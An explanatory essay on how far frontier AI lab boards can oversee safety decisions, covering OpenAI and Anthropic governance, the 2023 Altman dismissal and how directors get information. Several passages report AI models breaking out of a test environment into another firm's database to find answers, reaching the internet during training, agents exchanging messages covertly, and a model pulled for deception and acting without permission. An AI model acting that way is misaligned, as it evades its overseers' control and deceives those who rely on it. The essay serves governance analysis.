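# Whether a frontier AI lab's board can be relied on to oversee safety decisions

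## What does a board do about safety, and what would it take to rely on it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Like most companies, each lab has a board of directors, a small group that holds final authority over the company and can appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Directors meet from time to time, read papers that managers have prepared, vote on the largest questions and leave the rest to the chief executive and the staff.

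Some of the largest questions at a frontier lab concern safety. A safety decision is a decision about whether to train a model, use it inside the company, release, delay or withdraw it, or how to set its safeguards, based on the harm it could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. When Anthropic introduced its governance system, it argued that laws and social norms had yet to catch up with AI, which leaves more responsibility with whoever governs the company. California and the European Union have since passed some laws, but the company still makes the initial decision to train or release a model.

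### Who appoints whom

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive hires the managers. Shareholders can also remove directors and sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic concluded from this that every important mechanism of accountability in company law pushes directors towards the shareholders' financial interests. If a founder or a parent company holds most of the votes, that holder in effect picks the board.

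Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and with care, to those named by the law and the company's charter. In an ordinary company, those are the shareholders. OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This form legally allows a board to hold back a profitable model but gives the public no way to make the board do so. Anthropic conceded that the form alone does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders.

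Both companies therefore also changed who chooses their directors. Only the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, and it can also remove them, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board.

An independent director is not an executive and has no tie to the company or its managers that others would judge likely to bias decisions. Boards want such directors because executives who sit on the board vote on their own proposals. A full board seldom has time for technical detail, so it hands subjects such as accounts or pay to committees of a few directors, who study them and report back or decide on the board's behalf. In 2024, OpenAI did this for safety with its Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security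 practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the tests of major models, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns.

The committee works from a safety framework, a lab's own published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares several labs' frameworks. Their shared features include a timetable for testing, conditions under which the company would halt development, and some arrangement for holding the company to its commitments. The board's role is usually part of that last arrangement.

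### One release, from test results to the board

Under OpenAI's framework, when the company wants to release a model that may know enough biology to be dangerous, staff first run automated tests and compare the scores with levels fixed in advance. They use the model's highest settings and a version that almost never refuses a request, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a danger threshold, find that it has not, or ask for slower and deeper work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

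Suppose OpenAI's advisory group finds that a model has reached the "High" level in biology, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Staff then write a Safeguards Report on the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against them, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The advisory group reads the report and recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without involving the group.

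The board is outside this chain. Its committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But OpenAI's procedure does not require the chief executive to wait for the committee before a launch. The briefings that the company promised in 2024 fill part of that gap, but they come from the executives whose judgement the committee has to assess.

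Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than for each new release. The report covers all the models the company has released and the riskiest of those it uses internally. A significantly more capable model also gets its own published analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what follows for development and release. They then promptly send the report and their decisions to the board and the trust, so the directors normally learn of decisions after they are made.

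The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the report when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, that is, when the company relies on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the policy by the research institute GovAI, counts this among the "special cases" of extra oversight. Someone must decide when a case is special, and the policy leaves judgement calls on interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI has a similar arrangement one level down, where the advisory group decides whether a model falls under the framework if that is unclear. In both companies, people who answer to the chief executive have a large say in which cases get the fullest scrutiny.

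### What happens before anyone proposes a release

A release is the easiest safety decision for a board to see, because it comes with a proposal and a date, but a model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of versions of its models that lacked the usual guardrails. The models broke out of their isolated environment and into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, where they found answers to the test. None of these versions was available to the public, as the news outlet Transformer pointed out in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026). Reviewing releases, however carefully, would therefore have given a board no occasion to prevent the break-in.

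The hazard here lay in the test conditions. Testers remove a model's refusals to measure its full ability, so the version being tested can be more dangerous than the version on sale. Engineers decide how secure the test environment is, which network connections stay open and whether anyone monitors the test, and the release procedure does not require directors to review these choices.

OpenAI's framework applies mainly to deployments and only partly covers training runs and internal use. It covers an agent used only inside the company if the agent substantially advances the frontier of capability, and a model still in training if the company's own forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. For models at the highest level, "Critical", safeguards must be in place during development whatever the release plans are. Staff can still do a good deal of daily work without having to consult a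 director.

OpenAI has since turned its attention to these earlier stages. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also disclosed that the company's monitoring had previously not covered every training run in which models used tools. The announcement does not mention the board, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether directors ordered the pause, approved it or heard of it afterwards. In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026).

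New rules are coming, but their final form is uncertain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is loosely worded on the board's part in those reviews. It says determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, and the "may" seems to cover both bodies. That would leave the committee in a weaker position than if it had to see training decisions first.

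### Setting policy, approving decisions and checking afterwards

Some safety decisions must be made faster than a board can meet. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, on-call teams must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a critical alarm is false. IT之家 reported that the company later built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Directors can influence these decisions only by settling beforehand what counts as an alarm, who may stop the work and who may restart it.

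A board can set safety policy, approve particular decisions such as a launch, and check afterwards that staff followed the policy. These are different jobs, and a board can do one well and another badly. Directors may approve a launch that meets every rule when the rules are weak, or write strict rules and never learn that staff have broken them.

On paper the two companies' boards are strong in different places. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy and the board approves them, in consultation with the trust. At OpenAI the position is less clear. The company wrote in 2024 that the Safety and Security Committee would approve its safety framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI sends proposed changes to the advisory group and then through the standard process, in which the chief executive decides and the committee oversees.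 There is also a companion document, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit new Californian and European rules. Under that document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, material changes go to the committee "for oversight", a phrase that stops short of approval. For a single release the order flips, since OpenAI's committee has an express power of delay and Anthropic's directors ordinarily receive a decision already made. (Either board could presumably still overrule its chief executive under its general powers.)

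Outside checks have their own limits. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and its board gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches. The yearly review deliberately does not assess outcomes, so Anthropic could follow every step and still make a badly wrong judgement. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to examine its models during training and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces some of the terms. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. This work could tell directors a great deal, but publishing reports does not give Apollo a veto.

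### Five conditions

For any given safety decision, a board has to meet five conditions before others can rely on it:

- Authority: it can stop the action.
- Information: it learns of the danger in time.
- Capacity: it has the expertise, hours and staff to judge.
- Independence: its members do not lose by saying no.
- Staying power: its decision survives the reaction.

Company documents describe a board's authority more fully than the information it receives, but authority is of little use without information. The power to reverse a decision is useful when the company can undo the act, such as by withdrawing a model that runs on its own computers. The company cannot recall a model whose files it has published for anyone to copy, or undo a break-in at another firm. In such cases, information that reaches the board a day late is almost useless.

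A board's capacity to oversee safety depends partly on who sits on it. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, said Christiano would strengthen the safety committee's work. An expert like him can see what is missing from a briefing, but he still needs time to read the full test reports, and probably a staff member who does not also work for the chief executive.

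Whether directors are independent is a separate question from whether their decisions will last. A director whose wealth is in the company's shares may lose money by delaying a product, and so may never vote for a delay. A director with nothing to lose may vote for one, only for it to be overturned because investors, staff or whoever appoints the board will not accept it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the framework's first version, welcomed the board's explicit power to overrule because it gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive. It also raised the harder question of whether directors would be kept informed and feel able to use that power.

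All five conditions are necessary, and strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds 80% of the time and that they fail independently. All five would then hold together only about 33% of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Real failures probably cluster, since the same investor pressure can weaken both independence and staying power. Clustering would raise the figure, but not above 80%, because all five cannot hold together more often than any one of them holds.

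A board's voting record can't show whether the board can be relied on for safety. A board that has never rejected a proposal may approve whatever it receives, or managers may stop bad proposals before directors see them. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without a user's permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account in which the concerns came from the company's own researchers. If managers filter proposals that well every time, directors have nothing left to refuse. The directors may still deserve some of the credit, because managers tend not to propose what they expect the board to reject.

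Votes alone don't show whether a board is idle or well served by its managers. Telling the difference requires knowing which proposals managers changed after directors questioned them, which reports directors demanded that nobody had offered, and which dangerous cases never reached the board. Companies seldom publish this information. A single refusal is also weak evidence that a board is active, since the directors may have had little to lose by refusing.

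## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving. The directors said they could no longer trust what Altman told them. The dispute was not about whether to release a model, so it is only indirect evidence about safety vetoes, but it does show what can happen when a frontier lab's board uses its strongest power against management.

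Much of the detail about the dismissal comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026, and Musk lost. Few of the witnesses were neutral. Musk owns a rival AI company, and two former OpenAI executives who testified, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, have since founded AI companies. But Sutskever disclosed an OpenAI stake worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he has no obvious reason to want the company to fail.

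### A board with full control and no investors on it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and restructured in 2019 to raise capital. The nonprofit's board still controlled everything, including the for-profit arm that took investors' money. Its duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a still hypothetical AI that outperforms humans) benefits all humanity. Microsoft had invested $13 billion (Fortune, 2024) but had no seat on the board.

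The board had six directors. Three worked for the company: Altman as chief executive, Greg Brockman as president and board chair, and Sutskever as chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it described a majority of the board as independent and without equity in the company. That was true of the four directors who remained, three of whom were outsiders. On the full board of six, the outsiders needed a fourth vote, from a director who worked for the company, to remove Altman.

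McCauley testified that she was "cautiously optimistic" about this structure when she joined in 2018, because it seemed built to resist investor pressure. But it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial.

### What the directors say they were not told

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board first. Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter and testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

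Toner had already made several other complaints in a 2024 interview, which Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reproduces. She said Altman never told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Altman said in court that he had held the position temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received any money from the fund (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). That explains why he held the position, but it doesn't settle whether he should have told the board.

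Some of the complaints concerned safety. Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left directors unable to judge how well those processes worked. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

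Murati, then the chief technology officer, made the most specific allegation. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had said a new model did not need to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who ran that department, and his account differed from Altman's. When asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which also cites a report that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Yet Murati described the discrepancy as a "misalignment" between Altman and Kwon. Sutskever, who passed the story on to the directors, has since testified that he heard it only from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

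In autumn 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper for policymakers that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Altman then told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should resign, and that the director denied ever saying so. The directors were already discussing whether to dismiss Altman. Two executives had brought them complaints, screenshots and other documents and, by Toner's account, had told them that Altman could not and would not change. At the board's request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He confirmed in court that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year.

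The board dismissed Altman over a series of incidents rather than any single one. Toner said he could always offer an innocent explanation for each, but after years of this all four directors had stopped believing him. A board relies mainly on the chief executive for information about the company, and in her view it cannot do its job if it doesn't trust him.

Altman rejects this account. He told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also said he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to California Insider.

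### From the vote to the return

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Brockman, the board's chair, did not know they were doing this.

The next day, Friday the 17th, the directors told Altman he had not been consistently candid and declined to explain. By his account, he warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop. In the post, the directors said his lack of candour had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair but kept him as president. He resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports of three more departures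 that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

On Saturday and Sunday, directors talked to Altman about returning. They also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Toner called this an option worth considering "among our set of difficult options", while Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about it. He also said he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know that Microsoft was planning to hire OpenAI's staff.

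On Sunday the 19th the board decided against Altman's return. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider who had run the video-streaming site Twitch, and said in a statement that it "firmly stands by its decision". Murati would not sign the statement. She had been trying to bring Altman back, and she confirmed to him by text that night that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. At about 2:30 on Monday morning Altman asked her how things were going, and she replied "directionally very bad".

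By Monday the 20th, Microsoft had said Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI unit there, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire everyone at OpenAI. In a letter to the board, employees threatened to leave for the new unit. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier, also signed. Field counts more than 750 signatories, and Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the total staff at 770.

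Many of the employees who signed the letter also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, in which investors would buy shares from employees, and press reports at the time said it valued the company at about $86 billion. Toner said some staff had been "about to make a lot of money" from the sale. She also cited loyalty to colleagues, worry about losing jobs, and fear of Altman, whom she said staff had seen retaliate against critics. It is unclear from the letter which of these motives mattered most.

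On Tuesday the 21st, Pacific time, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors, Bret Taylor as chair and the economist Larry Summers. OpenAI told staff that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer, and the new board promised an independent review. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

People still disagree about how much of the final settlement Altman dictated. Musk's lawyer suggested in court that Altman had insisted on removing the old board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval. Toner said staff had heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, "with no accountability" and with a board of his choosing. She said the settlement matched neither outcome. D'Angelo stayed on the board and a review was promised, which partly supports her account.

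### What the law firm's review found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, but not the report. Toner and McCauley later complained in *The Economist* that neither employees nor the public had seen it.

According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about "product safety or security" or the pace of development. The board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. But the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. They had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". On a call with reporters, Taylor said the old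 board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed (OODA Loop, 2024).

The summary warrants caution because both directors who commissioned the review had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, so a finding strongly against him would have called their own position into question. The finding that the board stated its reasons accurately also doesn't establish that those reasons were correct, and the published summary never says whether Altman misled the directors.

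The sentence about product safety rules out the theory that an alarming technical advance prompted the dismissal, a theory Toner has also rejected, as Fortune (2024) reported. It leaves open whether Altman misinformed the board about safety procedures. David Schizer, a nonprofit-law expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely claimed it needed none, a board could not accept that, even if the model proved safe. The directors also seem to have worried about what Altman might do with more powerful systems. Murati told him in a text that they simply did not want his "hand on agi". Safety was probably part of why trust mattered so much to them, even though no product was in dispute.

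When Toner repeated her allegations in 2024, Taylor replied that he was disappointed she "continues to revisit these issues". He cited the review and noted that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Transformer noted that he did not address her specific claims.

### Why did the decision not last?

One explanation is that the board never had the power to make its decision last, because the people and money it governed could go elsewhere. The directors gave way after nearly the whole workforce threatened to leave for Microsoft, which could employ all of them. No court or shareholder vote overturned the dismissal. Nadella said publicly at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He later explained in court that he meant the computing power OpenAI ran on, the products built on its models, and access to those models through Microsoft. He testified that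 he wanted to hold on to "the band that created all this technology, one way or the other".

Sutskever has said under oath that when executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would betray the mission, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible view of the board's duty, since the directors owed their loyalty to the mission and not to the company's survival. But Microsoft's offer meant that if OpenAI collapsed, the work would probably continue at a company with no comparable mission. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she backed Altman's return because she expected Microsoft to care less about safety.

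If this explanation is right, careful planning alone would not have kept the decision from being reversed. The board would also have needed leverage before it acted, such as terms preventing its main investor from hiring the staff en masse, or enough senior people committed to staying.

The directors' critics point instead to poor preparation and to the board's silence about its reasons. Toner acknowledged that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, pulled their personnel files or consulted Microsoft. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification and testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted", even though her own complaints had helped to start it. Toner said Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimise its decision, while the directors had expected her to help do that. Murati and the directors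 do not seem to have settled this before Friday. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

Toner says the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they believed Altman would do everything he could to stop the plan if he learned of it. Given what they thought of him, this was reasonable, but it also meant they had no supporters in place when the news broke.

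It is less clear that explaining their decision would have kept the staff on the directors' side. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and during the weekend the directors took her through "all the reasons" Altman could not be chief executive, but her name still came first on the letter. Sutskever had written the memo, and he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Both knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, so they did not change sides because they were unaware of the board's reasons. A fuller explanation might have persuaded other employees, and if more of them had hesitated, Sutskever might have thought the company could survive.

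This explanation is the most encouraging for a future board, because most of the faults are fixable. Before they act, directors can commission an outside investigation, hear the chief executive's response, secure a successor's agreement and prepare a written explanation. An investigation would also have let the 2023 board check the claims that Sutskever had heard only second-hand.

The last possibility is that the board was wrong to dismiss Altman. According to Field and to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Altman denies the accusations, WilmerHale found that his conduct did not require removal, and Murati testified that he had at times been deceptive but called her concerns "completely management related" and wanted him to stay in charge. If the directors overreacted, staff and investors corrected their mistake, and the dismissal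 would have done more damage if nobody could have reversed it. In that case, a better prepared board might have chosen a milder step, such as a formal warning or new rules on what managers had to report.

But the evidence does not show that the directors were wrong. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all testified that Altman had lied to or misled people, and Zilis supports Toner's account about ChatGPT. Murati also said the problems with his management continued after he returned. A finding that his conduct did not mandate removal does not rule out that removing him was reasonable. The near-unanimous staff letter is weak evidence about whether the board was right, because employees signed it within days, when the board had given them almost no facts.

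The board gave in mainly because staff threatened to leave, and its poor preparation probably made the revolt larger and faster than it had to be. Whether the directors were right about Altman matters a great deal for judging them, but it explains less about the outcome, because hardly anyone who helped reverse the decision had seen the evidence.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues that the attempt to remove Altman backfired by the directors' own standards. Fried told Gioino that they thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI. Afterwards Altman was still there, but the directors who cared about safety had gone, followed by leading researchers who shared their concerns. Some of those researchers may have left for other reasons. Still, a board that tries and fails to remove a chief executive can end up with less influence over safety than if it had done nothing, which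 gives directors a reason to hesitate.

### The episode against the five conditions

The board had the authority to dismiss Altman. The votes of four directors were enough to remove him, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, and the dismissal took effect without a court ruling.

The board's main complaint against Altman was that he had not kept it informed. That lack of information would also have undermined a safety veto. The directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT was public, so they had no chance to vote on releasing it. What they eventually learned about Altman came largely from two executives who chose to speak up, and both later sided with him.

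The board's capacity was also weak. The directors weighed the complaints for several weeks, but they had no investigation of their own and little experience of such a conflict. Their independence was stronger. The three outsiders owned no equity, and they voted to remove a chief executive whose success was making other people rich. But they still needed the vote of Sutskever, who worked at the company and held equity, though he has said he was not worried about losing it.

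The board failed to sustain the dismissal and gave way within four days. Refusing to release a model might not provoke the same reaction, since the chief executive would keep his job and employees would have less reason to follow him to another company. Delaying one model also costs investors less than losing most of the staff, at least if the delay is short. But a refusal could be harder to sustain in other ways, because the chief executive would still be running the company and could argue against the decision every day. The evidence for it might also be too technical or too dangerous to publish, so the directors would again be asking staff and investors to take their word for it.

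## How do directors find out what is wrong?

OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and much of their information against Altman came from two executives who volunteered it. Boards usually get information in a more orderly way, but nearly all of it still comes from managers.

Managers choose the subjects and level of detail in the papers and briefings they prepare for the board. Companies may also have escalation rules, which require staff to tell the board when a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a danger threshold. These rules remove part of the managers' choice, although somebody still has to decide that the event has occurred.

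Directors can also ask for more information. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had often asked for further data before a final review and that this had delayed models, according to Not For Private Gain. That is a good sign, but asking only works when directors notice a gap, and they can't request the results of a test they have never heard of.

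### Where bad news gets lost

Staff may miss a fault because no test covers it or nobody is watching the system when it appears. They may also see the signs without understanding them. Not For Private Gain recounts that two months before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI team noticed supposedly separate AI agents exchanging messages but did not grasp what this meant.

Staff who do understand a problem may not report it, because they expect to fix it within days or fear being blamed for a delay. If they do tell a manager, the manager may decide that it is too small for the board. Reports that go further tend to soften on the way up, because each layer of management summarises for the next. Without anyone lying, an engineer's "we could not rule this out" can become "we found no evidence of this" in an executive's summary, and then a green mark in a board paper.

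In a lawsuit over the break-in, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs of trouble. No court has tested the allegation. The remedy would depend on which happened. If staff missed the signs, the company needs better monitoring and more people who can interpret the results. If managers ignored them, directors need a way to get information without going through those managers.

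### Why a strict board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, explains why a chief executive might withhold information from the board. In their model, the board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. He knows more about the company than the directors do, so their advice is only good if he shares what he knows. But his plans may differ from the ones shareholders would choose, and he dislikes being overruled. The information that improves the board's advice also helps directors see where to interfere.

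A CEO who tells the board more can get better advice but also invites more interference. An independent board monitors him more closely, so he has more to lose by telling it the truth and may tell it less. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board, if the better advice is worth more to them than the monitoring they lose.

This is a simplified version of the argument, not in the paper's own notation. Let A be the value of the board's advice to the chief executive, L his loss if the board overrules him, and d the amount by which sharing information raises the chance of that. He shares when A > d × L. Suppose A is 10 and L is 40. With a friendly board, d might be 0.2, so sharing adds 8 to his expected loss and he shares. A strict board might raise d to 0.5, in which case sharing adds 20 and he withholds the information, even though the strict board would have made better use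 of it.

The model does not show that frontier labs need friendlier directors, because it concerns shareholders' returns and assumes that the chief executive wants the board's advice. The head of a lab, surrounded by leading researchers, may expect to learn little about AI from part-time directors. If the value of their advice, A, is close to zero, he has no reason to volunteer bad news even to a friendly board.

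The model also assumes that the CEO can choose what to disclose. Binding escalation rules and information sources he doesn't control take away some of that choice. A strict board that depends on voluntary disclosure is in the worst position. OpenAI's 2023 board roughly fits that description, although one case can't show that it heard so little because it was strict.

Adams and Ferreira also compare single boards with two-tier systems, in which one body advises and another supervises. The split lets a chief executive seek advice without giving the same information to the people who might overrule him, but the supervisors still need their own way of finding things out.

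### When outside directors help

Comparing companies with many and few outside directors is a poor way to tell whether outsiders help, because companies choose their own boards. For example, a company in trouble may add outsiders, who then appear to have caused the trouble. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, avoids this problem.

After the Enron-era accounting scandals, new American rules required listed companies to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors. Some companies already complied, while others had to change their boards. One study used this difference to isolate the board changes that regulation had forced, and compared them with changes in company performance between 2000 and 2005. It measured performance by return on assets, stock returns and Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value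 with the value of its assets.

They also estimated how hard it was for an outsider to understand each company, using the number of financial analysts who followed it, how much the analysts' forecasts disagreed and how wrong the forecasts were. Adding outside directors improved performance where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get, so an average across all the companies would have hidden both effects.

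A frontier lab seems to be the kind of company that outsiders would find hard to learn about. Its work is highly technical, much of it is secret, and even its own researchers are often surprised by what a new model can do. The study suggests that appointing more outside directors may achieve little unless the company also becomes easier for them to understand. But it measured financial performance at listed companies, not accidents, and a board that delays a dangerous model might lower profits by doing its job well. The study therefore doesn't show whether outside directors make a lab safer.

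### How much can a board infer from silence?

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the models proposed for release have a serious fault. Managers detect 80% of these faults and report half of those they detect. They never report a fault that doesn't exist.

If 100 out of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and managers detect 80 of those faults but report only 40, the board hears nothing about the other 60 faulty models. It also hears nothing about the 900 sound ones. When managers report no problem, the chance of a serious fault is therefore 60 in 960, or 6.25%. That is lower than the initial 10%, but by much less than directors may suppose.

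An independent channel that catches half of all faults, whether or not managers report them, would find 30 of the 60 that the board would otherwise have missed. If neither source reports a fault, the chance that one exists falls to 30 in 930, or about 3.2%.

That result depends on the channel being independent. If it only reviews management's own test results, it can't find the 20 faults that managers never detected. If such a channel finds half of the 40 faults they detected and withheld, 40 faults remain among 940 silent cases, or about 4.3%.

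Candour from managers would reduce the risk even more. If they reported everything they detected, only 20 faults would stay hidden, and the risk would fall to about 2.2% without an extra channel. The worry that a new channel could make managers report less therefore has some force. If managers stopped reporting altogether but the channel still caught half of all faults, the remaining risk would be 50 in 950, or about 5.3%, still better than the 6.25% the board began with. But if the channel caught only 10% of faults and managers stopped reporting, the risk would be 90 in 990, or about 9.1%, which is worse than having no channel.

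Real channels also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly flagged 10% of the sound models, directors would receive 90 false alarms alongside the 30 faults that managers had not reported. Only a quarter of these 120 new warnings would be real, and someone would have to work out which ones.

### Internal audit

A company's internal audit unit checks whether its controls work and reports to the board as well as to managers. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed such units for AI companies in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He drew on an arrangement common in large companies, in which the staff who build a product manage its risks from day to day, risk and compliance teams set rules and challenge the staff's decisions, and internal auditors check whether all of this is working.

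Schuett argues that auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. They would be especially useful for detecting warnings that are softened before they reach directors. An auditor could take a sample of past releases and trace each raw test result up to the paper that directors read, noting where any warnings grew milder.

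Schuett also describes the limits of internal audit. It adds friction, senior managers can capture it, and it depends on people who can recognise bad practices. Few people in AI can do this, and many of them would probably come from the teams whose work they had to check. The board can reduce the risk of capture by deciding itself who runs the audit unit, what that person earns and whether they can be dismissed. Even then, auditors mostly check whether existing controls work, and are less likely to discover a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

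### Direct access to staff

The people who run the tests usually know about a fault first. A director who can talk to them without an executive in the room avoids most of the summarising that happens before information reaches the board, and can ask what they left out of the report and why.

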